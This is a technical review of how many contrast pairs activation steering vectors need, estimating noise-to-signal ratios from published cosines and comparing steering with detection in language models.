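Some studies use as many pairs as they can get. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) follows an earlier method in using up to 1,000 pairs for each of seven tasks. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, which is at the low end of the range.

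The table separates papers that varied the number of examples from those that simply chose a number. Refusal is the most common target, and all five of its example counts were chosen rather than varied.

| Paper | Target | Examples per vector | How the number was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 500 concepts | 72 pairs | tested, 3 to 72 pairs |
| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours | 200 examples | tested, from about 10 examples |
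| Braun | 36 behaviours | 250 pairs | tested, 10 to 150 pairs |
| Hao and colleagues | personality and safety traits | up to 800 samples | tested, from 1 sample |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | several behaviours | about 50 pairs | chosen |
| *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* | risk-taking | 60 pairs | chosen |
| *What Drives Representation Steering?* | refusal | 128 + 128 requests | chosen |
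| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | refusal | 128 + 128 requests | chosen |
| *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* | refusal | 200 contrastive examples | chosen |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | refusal | 450 + 450 requests | chosen |
| *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* | seven tasks | 700 to 1,000 pairs | chosen |
| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | personas | up to 1,000 responses | chosen |
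| *ALTSTEER* | refusal | 2,500 examples in two classes | chosen |

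## What noise-to-signal ratio do published results imply?

None of these papers reports ν, but it can be estimated from the cosine between two vectors computed from known numbers of pairs. Braun's convergence experiment is the best starting point because it compares the vectors directly, but his cosines first need a correction for the pairs each subset shares with the reference.

### Correcting for shared pairs

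Let δ̂_m be the vector from a subset of m pairs, and δ̂_N the vector from the full set of N pairs that contains it. Write ē_m and ē_N for their errors. The error of the full set is a weighted average of the subset's error and the error of the other N − m pairs:

ē_N = (m/N) ē_m + ((N − m)/N) ē_rest.

The other pairs are independent of the subset, so ē_m·ē_rest averages to zero. The average of ē_m·ē_N is therefore m/N times the average of ‖ē_m‖², which is trace(Σ_D)/m. The product is trace(Σ_D)/N, whatever the size of the subset. The inner product of the two vectors then averages to

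‖δ‖² + trace(Σ_D)/N = ‖δ‖²(1 + ν/N),

and their squared lengths average to ‖δ‖²(1 + ν/m) and ‖δ‖²(1 + ν/N). Replacing each quantity by its average, as in the simple alignment formula, gives

**cosine ≈ √((1 + ν/N)/(1 + ν/m)).**

If there is no signal, ν is infinite and the cosine is √(m/N). A pure-noise vector from 100 of the 500 pairs would therefore have a cosine of about 0.45 with the vector from all 500, and one from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55. Such a convergence curve always reaches 1 at m = N, whether or not the data contain a concept, so the evidence for a concept is how far the curve lies above √(m/N).

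Solving for ν, with c for the measured cosine, gives

ν ≈ (1 − c²)/(c²/m − 1/N).

### What Braun's thresholds imply

Braun does not convert his cosines into a noise-to-signal ratio, so we calculate the values of ν below from the two rounded thresholds that most of his datasets passed.

A cosine of exactly 0.9 at 100 of 500 pairs gives ν = 0.19/(0.0081 − 0.0020), or about 31. The alignment with the true direction at 100 pairs is then 1/√1.31, or about 0.87. A cosine of exactly 0.95 at 150 pairs gives ν of about 24 and a true alignment of 0.93. Ignoring the overlap and treating the two cosines as true alignments would give ν of 23 and 16, which are too low by about a quarter and a third.

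Most datasets did better than these thresholds, so 31 and 24 are rough upper limits on ν for those datasets, not typical values. The limits are rough because ν changes quickly when the cosine is close to 1. At 150 pairs, a cosine of 0.97 would mean a ν of 14, and a cosine of 0.93 would mean 36. The limits don't apply to the minority of datasets that missed the thresholds. A dataset that reached only 0.8 at 100 pairs would have a ν of about 82 and would need about 760 pairs for an alignment of 0.95.

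Even so, both values are less than 1% of the model's 4,096 dimensions and of the ν that the argument from random subspaces would require. With ν at 31 or less, 250 pairs give an alignment of at least 0.94, compared with the 0.25 predicted from that argument.

The rule of one example per dimension fails here because the noise in each dimension is small. Trace(Σ_D) divided by d is the average variance per dimension, so ν equals d only if the noise in an average dimension is as large as the whole signal. When ν is 24 and d is 4,096, the average variance per dimension is 0.6 per cent of ‖δ‖², which is a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of the length of δ. In a single pair, thousands of these errors combine to about five times the length of δ. The total is similar in the running example, where 100 pairs were enough for an alignment of 0.89.

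The value of ν depends as much on how the pairs are written as on the behaviour. The limits of 31 and 24 are for questions that end in a prefilled answer, such as (A) or (B). Braun also tried prompts without a prefilled answer, in which an instruction before the question encourages the behaviour in one prompt of each pair and discourages it in the other. In most datasets, subsets of only ten of these pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the reference, so ν is at most about 1.1, which means the noise in a single pair is at most slightly longer than the signal.

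These fast-converging vectors did not steer better on average. Braun wrote the instructions separately for each dataset. If all pairs in a dataset share the same two instructions, any quirk of their wording is the same in every pair, so it counts as part of δ instead of as noise. This lowers ν without making δ a better representation of the behaviour.

The low ν of instruction prompts may also explain the cosines above 0.99 in Braun's shorter paper with Eickhoff and others. Two random sets of 200 from the same 1,000 samples would have a cosine of about 0.996 if ν were near 1, but only 0.91 if ν were near 24, as it is for prefilled questions.

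### Splitting the pairs in half

Researchers with their own data can avoid the overlap by dividing their pairs at random into two halves of m pairs each, computing a vector from each half, and taking the cosine ρ between them. The two errors are independent, so ρ is about 1/(1 + ν/m), and

**ν ≈ m(1/ρ − 1).**

The vector from all 2m pairs has an alignment of 1/√(1 + ν/(2m)) with δ. Substituting for ν gives

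**alignment of the full set ≈ √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)).**

Suppose a researcher splits 60 pairs into two halves of 30, and the vectors from the two halves have a cosine of 0.5. Then ν = 30 × (2 − 1) = 30, and the vector from all 60 pairs has an alignment of √(1/1.5), or about 0.82. An alignment of 0.95 would take 9.26 × 30 pairs, or about 280, so the researcher needs about 220 more.

The expression 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is the Spearman–Brown formula, which is more than a century old and which psychologists use to estimate a questionnaire's reliability. As *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) explains, they split the questions into two random halves, correlate people's scores on the halves, and use the formula to convert that correlation into the reliability of the whole test. The square root of this reliability is the correlation between the test score and a noise-free score. *Can LLM-Simulated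 Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the square root to calculate how well a perfect prediction could match a survey with a limited number of respondents.

Splitting the sample also gives a baseline for comparing two different directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's directions for two types of clinical error. It compares their cosine with the cosine between two half-sample estimates of the same direction, which sampling noise keeps below 1. If the half-sample cosine is 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 between two concept directions, each estimated from as many examples as one half, is not evidence that the concepts differ.

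A single split depends on which pairs happen to fall in which half, so it makes sense to repeat it and average. If one averages the inner product of the two half-vectors over every possible split of n pairs, the result is exactly the corrected squared length introduced earlier, ‖δ̂‖² − trace(S_D)/n. With saved activations and independent pairs, one can therefore skip the splitting and compute

ν ≈ trace(S_D)/(‖δ̂‖² − trace(S_D)/n).

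Splitting is still useful when related pairs, such as those on the same topic, have to stay in the same half.

Repeated splits remove the luck of the split but not the luck of the sample. If the noise is Gaussian and little of it lies along δ, the corrected squared length has a relative standard deviation of about

(ν/n) × √(2/PR),

where PR is the participation ratio. For the researcher with 60 pairs and ν = 30, that is 7 per cent if PR is 100 and 35 per cent if PR is 4. An error of that size in either direction would put the estimate of ν at about 22 or 46, and the number of pairs needed at about 205 or 430. Braun's estimates suffer much less from this problem, because with 500 pairs and ν = 24 the figure is only about 3 per cent even if PR is 4.

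A single split gives an even worse estimate. The two unlucky estimates in the earlier example of spiked noise, with cosines of 0.92 and 0.31, would imply a ν of about 8 and 225, respectively, instead of 25. A ρ at or below zero gives no usable estimate and means only that the signal is too weak to detect with the available pairs.

### Testing the formula on a thousand concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can test the split-half formula. For each of 1,036 concepts, such as honesty about one's limits, language models wrote 1,000 stories that show the concept and 1,000 that show its opposite. The researchers recorded activations in three families of open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, averaged them over each story's words, and computed the mean differences between the two sets of stories.

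When the two kinds of story were drawn independently, two vectors from separate samples of 128 stories per side had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model, which implies a ν of about 9.6 to 12.7. With that ν, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.39 to 0.45 between vectors from eight stories per side. The measured cosine was 0.39 to 0.47, so the formula fits well across a sixteenfold change in sample size, at least for a typical concept.

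Scherbakov and colleagues also used matched stories. For each pair, a language model invented a setup, then wrote one story for the concept and one for its opposite, in the same language and genre. When both stories in a pair stayed in the same set, the cosine between vectors from separate sets was 0.988 to 0.990 with 250 pairs per set and 0.994 to 0.995 with 500. Both ranges imply a ν of 2.5 to 3.0.

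The matched and unmatched results come from the same models and layers, so the fall in ν from about 11 to under 3 measures how much pairing helps. About three quarters of the noise in independently drawn stories appears to be shared between partners and to cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This is plausible because the stories are in five languages and ten genres, which must affect the activations a good deal. To reach an alignment of 0.95, a researcher would need roughly 100 unmatched stories per side but only about 25 matched pairs.

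How quickly the vector converges depends much more on the concept than on the model. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the concepts by the average cosine between vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs, and the rankings from any two models correlated at 0.91 or higher. Vocabulary explains part of the ranking. The vector converged more slowly when the two kinds of story used more similar words, with a correlation of about 0.6 in each model.

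Low values of ν call for caution because different vocabulary lengthens δ, and some of that extra length may represent the words instead of the concept. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were all among the slowest 5 per cent in every model, so a researcher who studies deception should not expect a typical ν.

### A concept that is noisier in some languages

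*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable values. The researchers studied one concept, sentiment, using pairs of short messages on the same topic, with the writer pleased in one and annoyed in the other. Each language had 100 pairs on 25 topics. The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure the split-half cosine. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half, so one half had 28 pairs and the other had 32.

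With activations from the final token, the cosines in four models ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. These correspond to a ν of about 4 to 11 for English, 9 to 21 for Hausa, and 45 to 270 for Yoruba. The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 comparisons the researchers could complete across different choices of topics. The researchers note that the tokenizers split Yoruba words into more pieces than English words, but that the models also saw different amounts of training text in each language, so the cause is unknown.

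The Yoruba values are very uncertain. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the cosine was 0.185, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.008 to 0.361, which puts ν between about 50 and 3,700. For the smallest Gemma model, the cosine's interval includes zero. The English estimate of ν for that same model is much more precise, at about 5 with an interval from 3 to 8.

In the same experiment, one vector had a low ν but captured the wrong concept. The researchers normally rejected any layer where the sentiment vector had a cosine above 0.15 with a direction for sentence length. Without that rule, they would have chosen layer 2 of one model for Yoruba, where vectors averaged over all tokens had a split-half cosine of 0.943, which implies a ν of about 1.2. The sentiment vector at that layer was easy to estimate because it measured message length, as shown by its cosine of 0.997 with the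 length direction.

The table lists the implied values, all calculated from the cosines in the three studies. The last column is ν times 9.26, which for unmatched stories is the number of stories per side.

| Data | Pairs in each vector | Cosine | Implied ν | Pairs for an alignment of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun, prefilled answers | 100, within 500 | above 0.9 in most datasets | below 31 | below 290 |
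| Braun, prefilled answers | 150, within 500 | above 0.95 in most datasets | below 24 | below 225 |
| Braun, instructions only | 10, within 500 | above 0.95 in most datasets | below 1.1 | about 10 or fewer |
| Scherbakov and colleagues, unmatched stories | 8 and 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 9–13 | 85–115 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues, unmatched stories | 128 and 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 10–13 | 90–115 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues, matched stories | 250 and 250 | 0.988–0.990 | 2.5–3.0 | 25–30 |
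| Said and colleagues, English | 28 and 32 | 0.74–0.87 | 4–11 | 40–100 |
| Said and colleagues, Hausa | 28 and 32 | 0.59–0.76 | 9–21 | 85–195 |
| Said and colleagues, Yoruba | 28 and 32 | 0.10–0.40 | 45–270 | 420–2,500 |

When pairs come in groups, each group must stay on one side of the split, as in the work of Said and colleagues. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows why this matters for emotion directions in a speech model. The "angry" directions from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of only 0.65, and the paper attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions to shared voices.

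### Does a better ratio mean better steering?

If ν can be estimated from the pairs alone, it might also show in advance which vectors will steer well. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested nearly this idea in September 2026, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖δ̂‖²/(trace(Σ₊) + trace(Σ₋)),

with both covariance matrices estimated from the sample. Apart from sampling error, this is 1/ν for two classes sampled separately. Their vectors come from contrast pairs, so the relevant ν would use trace(Σ_D) instead, and the two can differ a good deal when partners share a long question.

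They used 38 datasets of paired answers (26 on personality and attitudes, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety) and six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built each vector from half of a dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Across datasets and layers, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, and was still 0.74 after they controlled for layer or dataset.

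To explain the correlation, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction. Each activation was the sum of a target feature and 20 to 120 background features with random strengths, and each vector came from 400 pairs. In 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the alignment between the estimated and true directions. They suggest that SNR predicts steerability because steering works to the extent that the vector recovers the true direction.

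The correlation of 0.91 is unsurprising, however. With 400 pairs in every run, the alignment is close to 1/√(1 + ν/400), which rises steadily with 1/ν, so almost any experiment of this design would produce a rank correlation near 1. They also found only a weak correlation, −0.33, between SNR and the number of background features, but this reflects the ranges they chose. The squared gap between the classes varied by a factor of 81, while the number of background features varied only by a factor of six. Those ranges alone would produce a correlation of about −0.4 on a logarithmic scale.

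The result for real models is more informative, but it has two possible weaknesses. One is that SNR uses the squared length of δ̂, which exceeds that of δ. For separately sampled classes of n examples each, this adds about 1/n to the ratio. Braun's datasets have 1,000 questions each, so n is 500 and the excess is 0.002. That is 5 per cent of the true ratio when ν is 25, but it would double the ratio when ν is 500. The excess is nearly the same for datasets of equal size, so it cannot explain a correlation of 0.76. It matters more in the artificial data. With the smallest gap and 20 background features, ν is about 11,000 if partners have independent backgrounds, and the excess is nearly 30 times the true ratio. This probably helps explain why the rank correlation was 0.91 and not closer to 1.

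The other, more serious weakness is that steerability and SNR both tend to rise with the length of the vector. The squared length is the numerator of SNR, and a longer vector pushes the activations further for the same multiplier, whether or not its direction is accurate. In their appendix, Bhattarai and Alhanai define steering as adding λμ, where λ is the multiplier and μ is the raw mean difference, and they do not mention rescaling μ to a common length.

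They partly address this in another appendix, which correlates steerability with each part of the ratio for the 26 personality and attitude datasets.

| Model | Squared length alone | Total noise alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.70 |
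| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, length alone provides most of the predictive power, and in the smaller Qwen model it predicts steerability better than SNR does. In the Llama models, length has almost no linear correlation with steerability until it is divided by the noise. This is consistent with noise mattering, but it could also reflect differences in scale between layers. The correlations pool many layers, and activations tend to grow with depth. A vector twice as long has no greater effect at a layer where everything else is also twice as long. SNR could therefore be the better predictor simply because dividing by the noise measures length relative to each layer's scale.

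*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the mean activation difference and how strongly the steered responses expressed the behaviour. This doesn't contradict the result for SNR, because the study scored written responses instead of preferences between two answers and did not divide the difference by the noise.

Estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason some datasets steer so much better than others. With 500 pairs, the alignment is 0.98 if ν is 25 and 0.91 if ν is 100. Noise also doesn't change the average push along δ. If the datasets are about as noisy as Braun's, most of the vectors were already accurate, and the correlation of 0.76 more likely arises because concepts with a large, consistent effect on the activations are easier to steer. SNR would then help in choosing concepts, but a low SNR would not mean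 that more pairs would fix the steering.

One could test this by giving all vectors at a layer the same length before measuring steerability. Scherbakov and colleagues already steer this way, setting each vector's length to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length at its layer. Repeating the measurement with 25, 100 and 400 pairs from the same datasets would then show how much of the correlation comes from estimation error, because only that part should shrink with more pairs.

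## Why can a vector work before its direction is accurate?

A vector estimated from 16 pairs can steer a model reliably even if it points more than 50 degrees away from δ. Alignment weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions affect the model's behaviour far more than others.

### The intended effect

Let b be a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference in log-probability between the answer that shows it and the answer that does not. If we add a small vector v to an activation, b changes by about gᵀv, the inner product of v with the gradient g. Each coordinate of g gives the change in b per unit change in that coordinate of the activation. Adding δ̂ therefore changes b by

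gᵀδ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵀ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Each term is a single number, the effect of adding one pair's difference by itself. Over the population these numbers have mean gᵀδ and variance gᵀΣ_D g, so

**the effect of δ̂ has mean gᵀδ and variance gᵀΣ_D g/n.**

Noise perpendicular to g does not appear in this formula, so it can double the trace, and therefore ν, without changing how many pairs are needed for the intended effect.

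Suppose the noise is Gaussian, the effect of a single pair has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and ν is 30. The table shows how the effect and the direction improve as n grows.

| Pairs | Standard deviation of the effect | Chance of the wrong sign | Alignment with δ | Length relative to δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16% | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 2% | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 25% | under 0.01% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
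| 64 | 13% | under 0.01% | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 6% | under 0.01% | 0.95 | 1.06 |

With 16 pairs, the effect is typically within 25 per cent of its true value, although the alignment is only 0.59.

A standard deviation as large as the mean is pessimistic if the noise is even. With ν = 30 and 4,096 dimensions, even noise has a standard deviation along each direction of about 9 per cent of the length of δ. If g and δ have a cosine of 0.3, the standard deviation of a single pair's effect is then only 29 per cent of the mean effect. Uneven noise can make the effect vary much more. In multiple-choice questions, g includes the direction that separates the letters A and B, so a vector computed from a sample with more A's than B's among its positive answers pushes the model towards A whatever the question. Researchers can check their data by computing g with one backward pass per test prompt and projecting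 every pair difference onto it.

### The unintended push

With 16 pairs and ν = 30, the error is 1.37 times as long as δ, and δ̂ is 1.7 times as long as δ. Adding δ̂ without rescaling it gives the full intended effect on average, plus a larger push in unrelated directions. Shrinking δ̂ to the length of δ reduces its component along δ, and therefore the average effect, to 59 per cent of the full value. Multiplying the rescaled vector by 1.7 restores both the effect and the unrelated push.

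The damage depends on how sensitive the model is to the unrelated push. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measures this sensitivity in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare each model's next-token probabilities with and without the added vector. For a small vector v, the divergence is approximately ½vᵀGv, where the matrix G comes from the gradients of the model's output scores. This approximation closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions over a wide range of strengths.

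Averaging the same expression over samples of n pairs gives the expected side effect of adding αδ̂:

**(α²/2) × [δᵀGδ + trace(GΣ_D)/n].**

The first term is the side effect of a perfect estimate, and adding pairs does not reduce it. The second comes from estimation error and falls as 1/n. If we scale δ̂ and δ to have the same side effect, δ̂ has about 1/√(1 + ν_G/n) times the effect of δ, where ν_G = trace(GΣ_D)/δᵀGδ. This is the alignment formula with each direction weighted by the model's sensitivity to it.

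That weighting probably helps. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitivity is concentrated in about 23 to 47 effective directions, or roughly 1 per cent of the dimensions. Their mean-difference vectors had 90 per cent more effect on the output than random vectors of the same length. Since the divergence grows with the square of the effect, a random vector causes a little over a quarter as much divergence as a mean-difference vector of the same length. If estimation error behaved like a random vector, a ν of 30 would correspond to a ν_G of about 8. The vector from 16 pairs would then have 81 per cent of the effect of δ at the same side effect, instead of 59 per cent.

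Real estimation error follows the noisy directions of Σ_D, unlike a random push. Guda found that the main directions of variance barely affect the predicted next token, which suggests that ν_G could be smaller still. But nobody seems to have measured the sensitivity to the noise in pair differences, which could also be higher than the sensitivity to random directions.

The decline with n agrees with experiments by Hao and colleagues, where the 70-billion-parameter model's loss on the MMLU exam fell steeply up to about five samples and then levelled off. They also found that single-pair vectors made answers to new questions incoherent at lower strengths than vectors averaged over many pairs did. They attribute this difference to noise averaging out, which is plausible, although the single pairs were also written in a different format.

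### How far the linear argument holds

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B for truthfulness and for sentiment. They used 13 directions between the mean difference and a *covariance-adjusted* direction, which gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot within a class. For each direction, they found the steering strength that caused a fixed divergence on neutral sentences. They then predicted the steering effect by multiplying that strength by the direction's cosine with the mean difference, which assumes that only the part of the push along the mean difference matters.

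The predicted and measured curves had a correlation of at least 0.91 in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness in Qwen, one direction had a predicted effect of 0.79 times that of the mean difference and a measured effect of 0.80. The prediction was much too low in Gemma, where a direction with a predicted effect of 0.33 had a measured effect of 0.64. It was also too low for sentiment in the other two models, so some of the push perpendicular to the mean difference evidently steered the models too. The test supports the arithmetic of the push but does not show what real sampling error does, because these directions differ from the mean difference by design.

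The linear approximation fails if the vector is added too strongly. In Hao and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that matched the target behaviour rose until the strength reached about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in the 70B model, then fell as the models began to produce gibberish.

The gradient also changes from one prompt to another. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that most increases the probability of words related to a concept in each of several contexts. In most of the models, directions for the same concept from two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. In a new context, a direction from another context aligned with the concept's words at most 40 per cent as strongly as the new context's own best direction did.

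This matters less when the effect is averaged over many test prompts. The average of gᵀδ̂ is the inner product of δ̂ with the average gradient, so the formulas for mean and variance apply with the average gradient in place of g. On a single prompt, gᵀδ may be close to zero or negative, and adding more pairs only brings the effect closer to that value.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows such a reversal in Gemma 3 4B on two question sets, BBQ and SafetyBench. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already assigned more probability, even when that answer was incorrect. This is consistent with Shafran and Geva's finding that, while the text remained fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were already most likely.

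### Reading a concept from the activations

Noise matters differently when we use δ̂ to detect a concept. Suppose both classes have Gaussian activations with the same covariance Σ, and we compute δ̂ from n separate texts per class. We project a new activation h onto δ̂ and classify it by which side of the true midpoint m it falls on.

If the text shows the concept, h − m = δ/2 + z, where z is that text's own noise. Its score is

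δ̂ᵀ(h − m) = δ̂ᵀδ/2 + δ̂ᵀz.

For a given δ̂, the score has mean δ̂ᵀδ/2 and variance δ̂ᵀΣδ̂. The *separation* is the mean divided by the standard deviation, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(separation), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The average of δ̂ᵀδ over samples is ‖δ‖². Since δ̂ = δ + ē, and the error ē has covariance 2Σ/n, the average of δ̂ᵀΣδ̂ is δᵀΣδ + 2 trace(Σ²)/n. Replacing both quantities by their averages gives

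**separation ≈ (‖δ‖²/2) / √(δᵀΣδ + 2 trace(Σ²)/n).**

For vectors from contrast pairs, trace(ΣΣ_D) replaces 2 trace(Σ²).

The trace of Σ² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. The eigenvalues are squared because noise in a direction both adds error to δ̂ and makes the activations of new texts vary along that error. A few very noisy directions therefore do much more harm than the same total noise spread over thousands.

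In the running example, δ has length 2 and each class has a total noise of 50. The table compares the even spectrum over 4,096 dimensions with the spiked one, in which half the noise lies in a single direction perpendicular to δ. The last column shows the average accuracy over many samples, rather than the result of putting average values into the formula.

| Texts per class | Expected squared error | Accuracy, even noise | Accuracy, spiked noise (formula) | Accuracy, spiked noise (average) |
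|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96% | 52% | 57% |
| 10 | 10 | over 99.9% | 57% | 66% |
| 100 | 1 | over 99.9% | 71% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% | 96% |

With ten texts per class, the expected squared error is 10 whether the noise is even across directions or spiked. Classification is almost perfect with even noise, but average accuracy is only 66 per cent with spiked noise. The formula for spiked noise gives 57 per cent, which is somewhat too low because unlucky samples dominate the average variance.

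The same spiked vector can still steer well. If g points along δ, the noisy direction is perpendicular to g, so the intended effect varies by only about 2 per cent between samples of ten texts per class. As long as the linear approximation holds, the error along the noisy direction does not change the behaviour, even though it ruins detection.

When noise is even across directions, the separation equals the alignment times the best separation any linear detector could achieve, which is about 9 in the example. One text per class gives an alignment of only 0.20, but the resulting separation of about 1.8 is still enough for 96 per cent accuracy. A vector can therefore also detect a concept long before its direction is accurate, if the noise is spread across enough directions.

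### Noise accumulation in older work on classification

Statisticians studied this problem before it came up in language models, mainly in data with thousands of variables and few patients, such as gene measurements. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, call it *noise accumulation* because the small errors in the coordinates of a class mean add up, even if each coordinate is accurate. Their Theorem 4 gives the separation formula above for equal class sizes and noise of variance 1 in every direction.

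One simulation had 4,500 variables, about 90 of which carried a signal, and 30 training examples per class. A mean-difference classifier that divided each variable by its estimated variance had an error rate of 25 per cent when it used all the variables, but about 1 per cent when it used only the few that differed most clearly between the classes. With each variable's variance scaled to 1, the worst-case error provably approaches 50 per cent, no better than guessing, if the squared length of δ grows more slowly than √(d/n).

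Their formula for classes of unequal size implies that the classifier favours the larger class if we set the threshold at the midpoint of the two estimated means instead of the true midpoint. This happens because the estimated mean of the smaller class contains more noise and so lies farther from new texts. In the running example with even noise, a classifier built from 100 texts in one class and ten in the other would misassign about three quarters of new texts from the smaller class. With classes of equal size, using the estimated midpoint adds only a small random shift to the threshold.

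Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, identify a loss of accuracy that remains even without estimation error. When the true direction is known, the separation is (‖δ‖²/2)/√(δᵀΣδ), the formula above with unlimited n. It can still be poor if δ lies partly along a very noisy direction. The worst case is a δ halfway between the noisiest and the quietest direction. If the noisiest has 100 times the variance of the quietest, the mean difference can have an error rate of 35 per cent when the best linear detector's is 2 per cent.

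In one of their examples, every pair of variables has the same correlation, which creates a single dominant direction whose variance grows with d. The worst-case error then approaches 50 per cent as d increases. The spiked example avoids this loss because δ is perpendicular to the dominant direction, so its poor accuracy comes entirely from estimation.

### Good detectors that fail to steer

Sadeghi and Becker found the same contrast between detection and steering in their three models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89, while the best directions, all close to the covariance-adjusted end, scored 0.96 to 0.98. If scores are Gaussian and the threshold is midway between the two group means, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to 57 per cent accuracy and 0.97 to about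 91 per cent.

Steering gave the opposite result. At the same level of side effects, a direction near the best detector had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness and 76 to 100 per cent for sentiment. In every combination of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was, even when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering.

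Estimation error may explain some of the mean difference's weakness as a detector. For sentiment, the researchers estimated the direction from about 500 reviews per class. In the spiked example, sampling error would still lower accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points with that many examples per class. The rest of the weakness would come from the spread of activations along δ itself, which more reviews would not reduce. Repeating the detection test with more reviews would distinguish the two causes.

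Shafran and Geva took trained linear detectors and restricted each one to the 128 directions with the most influence on the model's output. The detectors' typical accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while their typical steering score rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. Much of what the unrestricted detectors relied on was therefore useful for recognising the concept but had little influence on what the model wrote.

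A concept can also be present in a layer without steering having any effect there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports this for five families of factual concepts at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. The concepts were detectable in the activations with a nonlinear measure, but a linear measure of their alignment with the model's output was zero, and adding the mean difference had no effect. In the linear argument, gᵀδ is close to zero even though δ is not. This may also be why *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that a larger difference between activations did not predict stronger steering, since the effect depends on both the length of δ and its angle to g.

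Adding a vector that detects a concept well can even suppress the corresponding behaviour. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed mean differences inside single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They found heads with this inverted effect for every combination of three models and five concepts. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, one vector for wealth-seeking had a detection AUROC of 0.97, yet the model chose fewer wealth-seeking answers as the strength of the added vector increased.

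In these heads gᵀδ is negative, so a larger sample would make the wrong effect more consistent. Torop and colleagues selected the heads with the strongest reversals, so their examples do not show how common such heads are. But the problem affects a standard method, which adds a vector to each of the heads that best detect a concept. Torop and colleagues changed the sign of a head's vector whenever adding it moved later heads away from the concept. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments on free-form answers.

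## Which errors remain however many pairs are added?

A vector can be very close to δ and still be wrong, because δ is the average difference between the two kinds of text in the dataset's population, and that difference may include more than the concept the researcher intended.

### Bias and sampling noise

Write τ for the intended direction, the difference that the concept alone would make, and b = δ − τ for the *bias*. The error relative to the intended direction is then δ̂ − τ = b + ē, where ē is the average deviation in the sample. Since ē averages to zero, so does the product b·ē, and

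**average of ‖δ̂ − τ‖² = ‖b‖² + trace(Σ_D)/n.**

Adding pairs shrinks only the second term. The two terms are equal at n = trace(Σ_D)/‖b‖², and with more pairs than that, bias makes up most of the error.

As in the running example, let the trace be 100 and let τ have length 2. Let b have length 1 and be perpendicular to τ. The last column of the table shows the cosine between two vectors, each computed from its own n pairs.

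| Pairs | Squared bias | Expected noise | Alignment with τ | Cosine between two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

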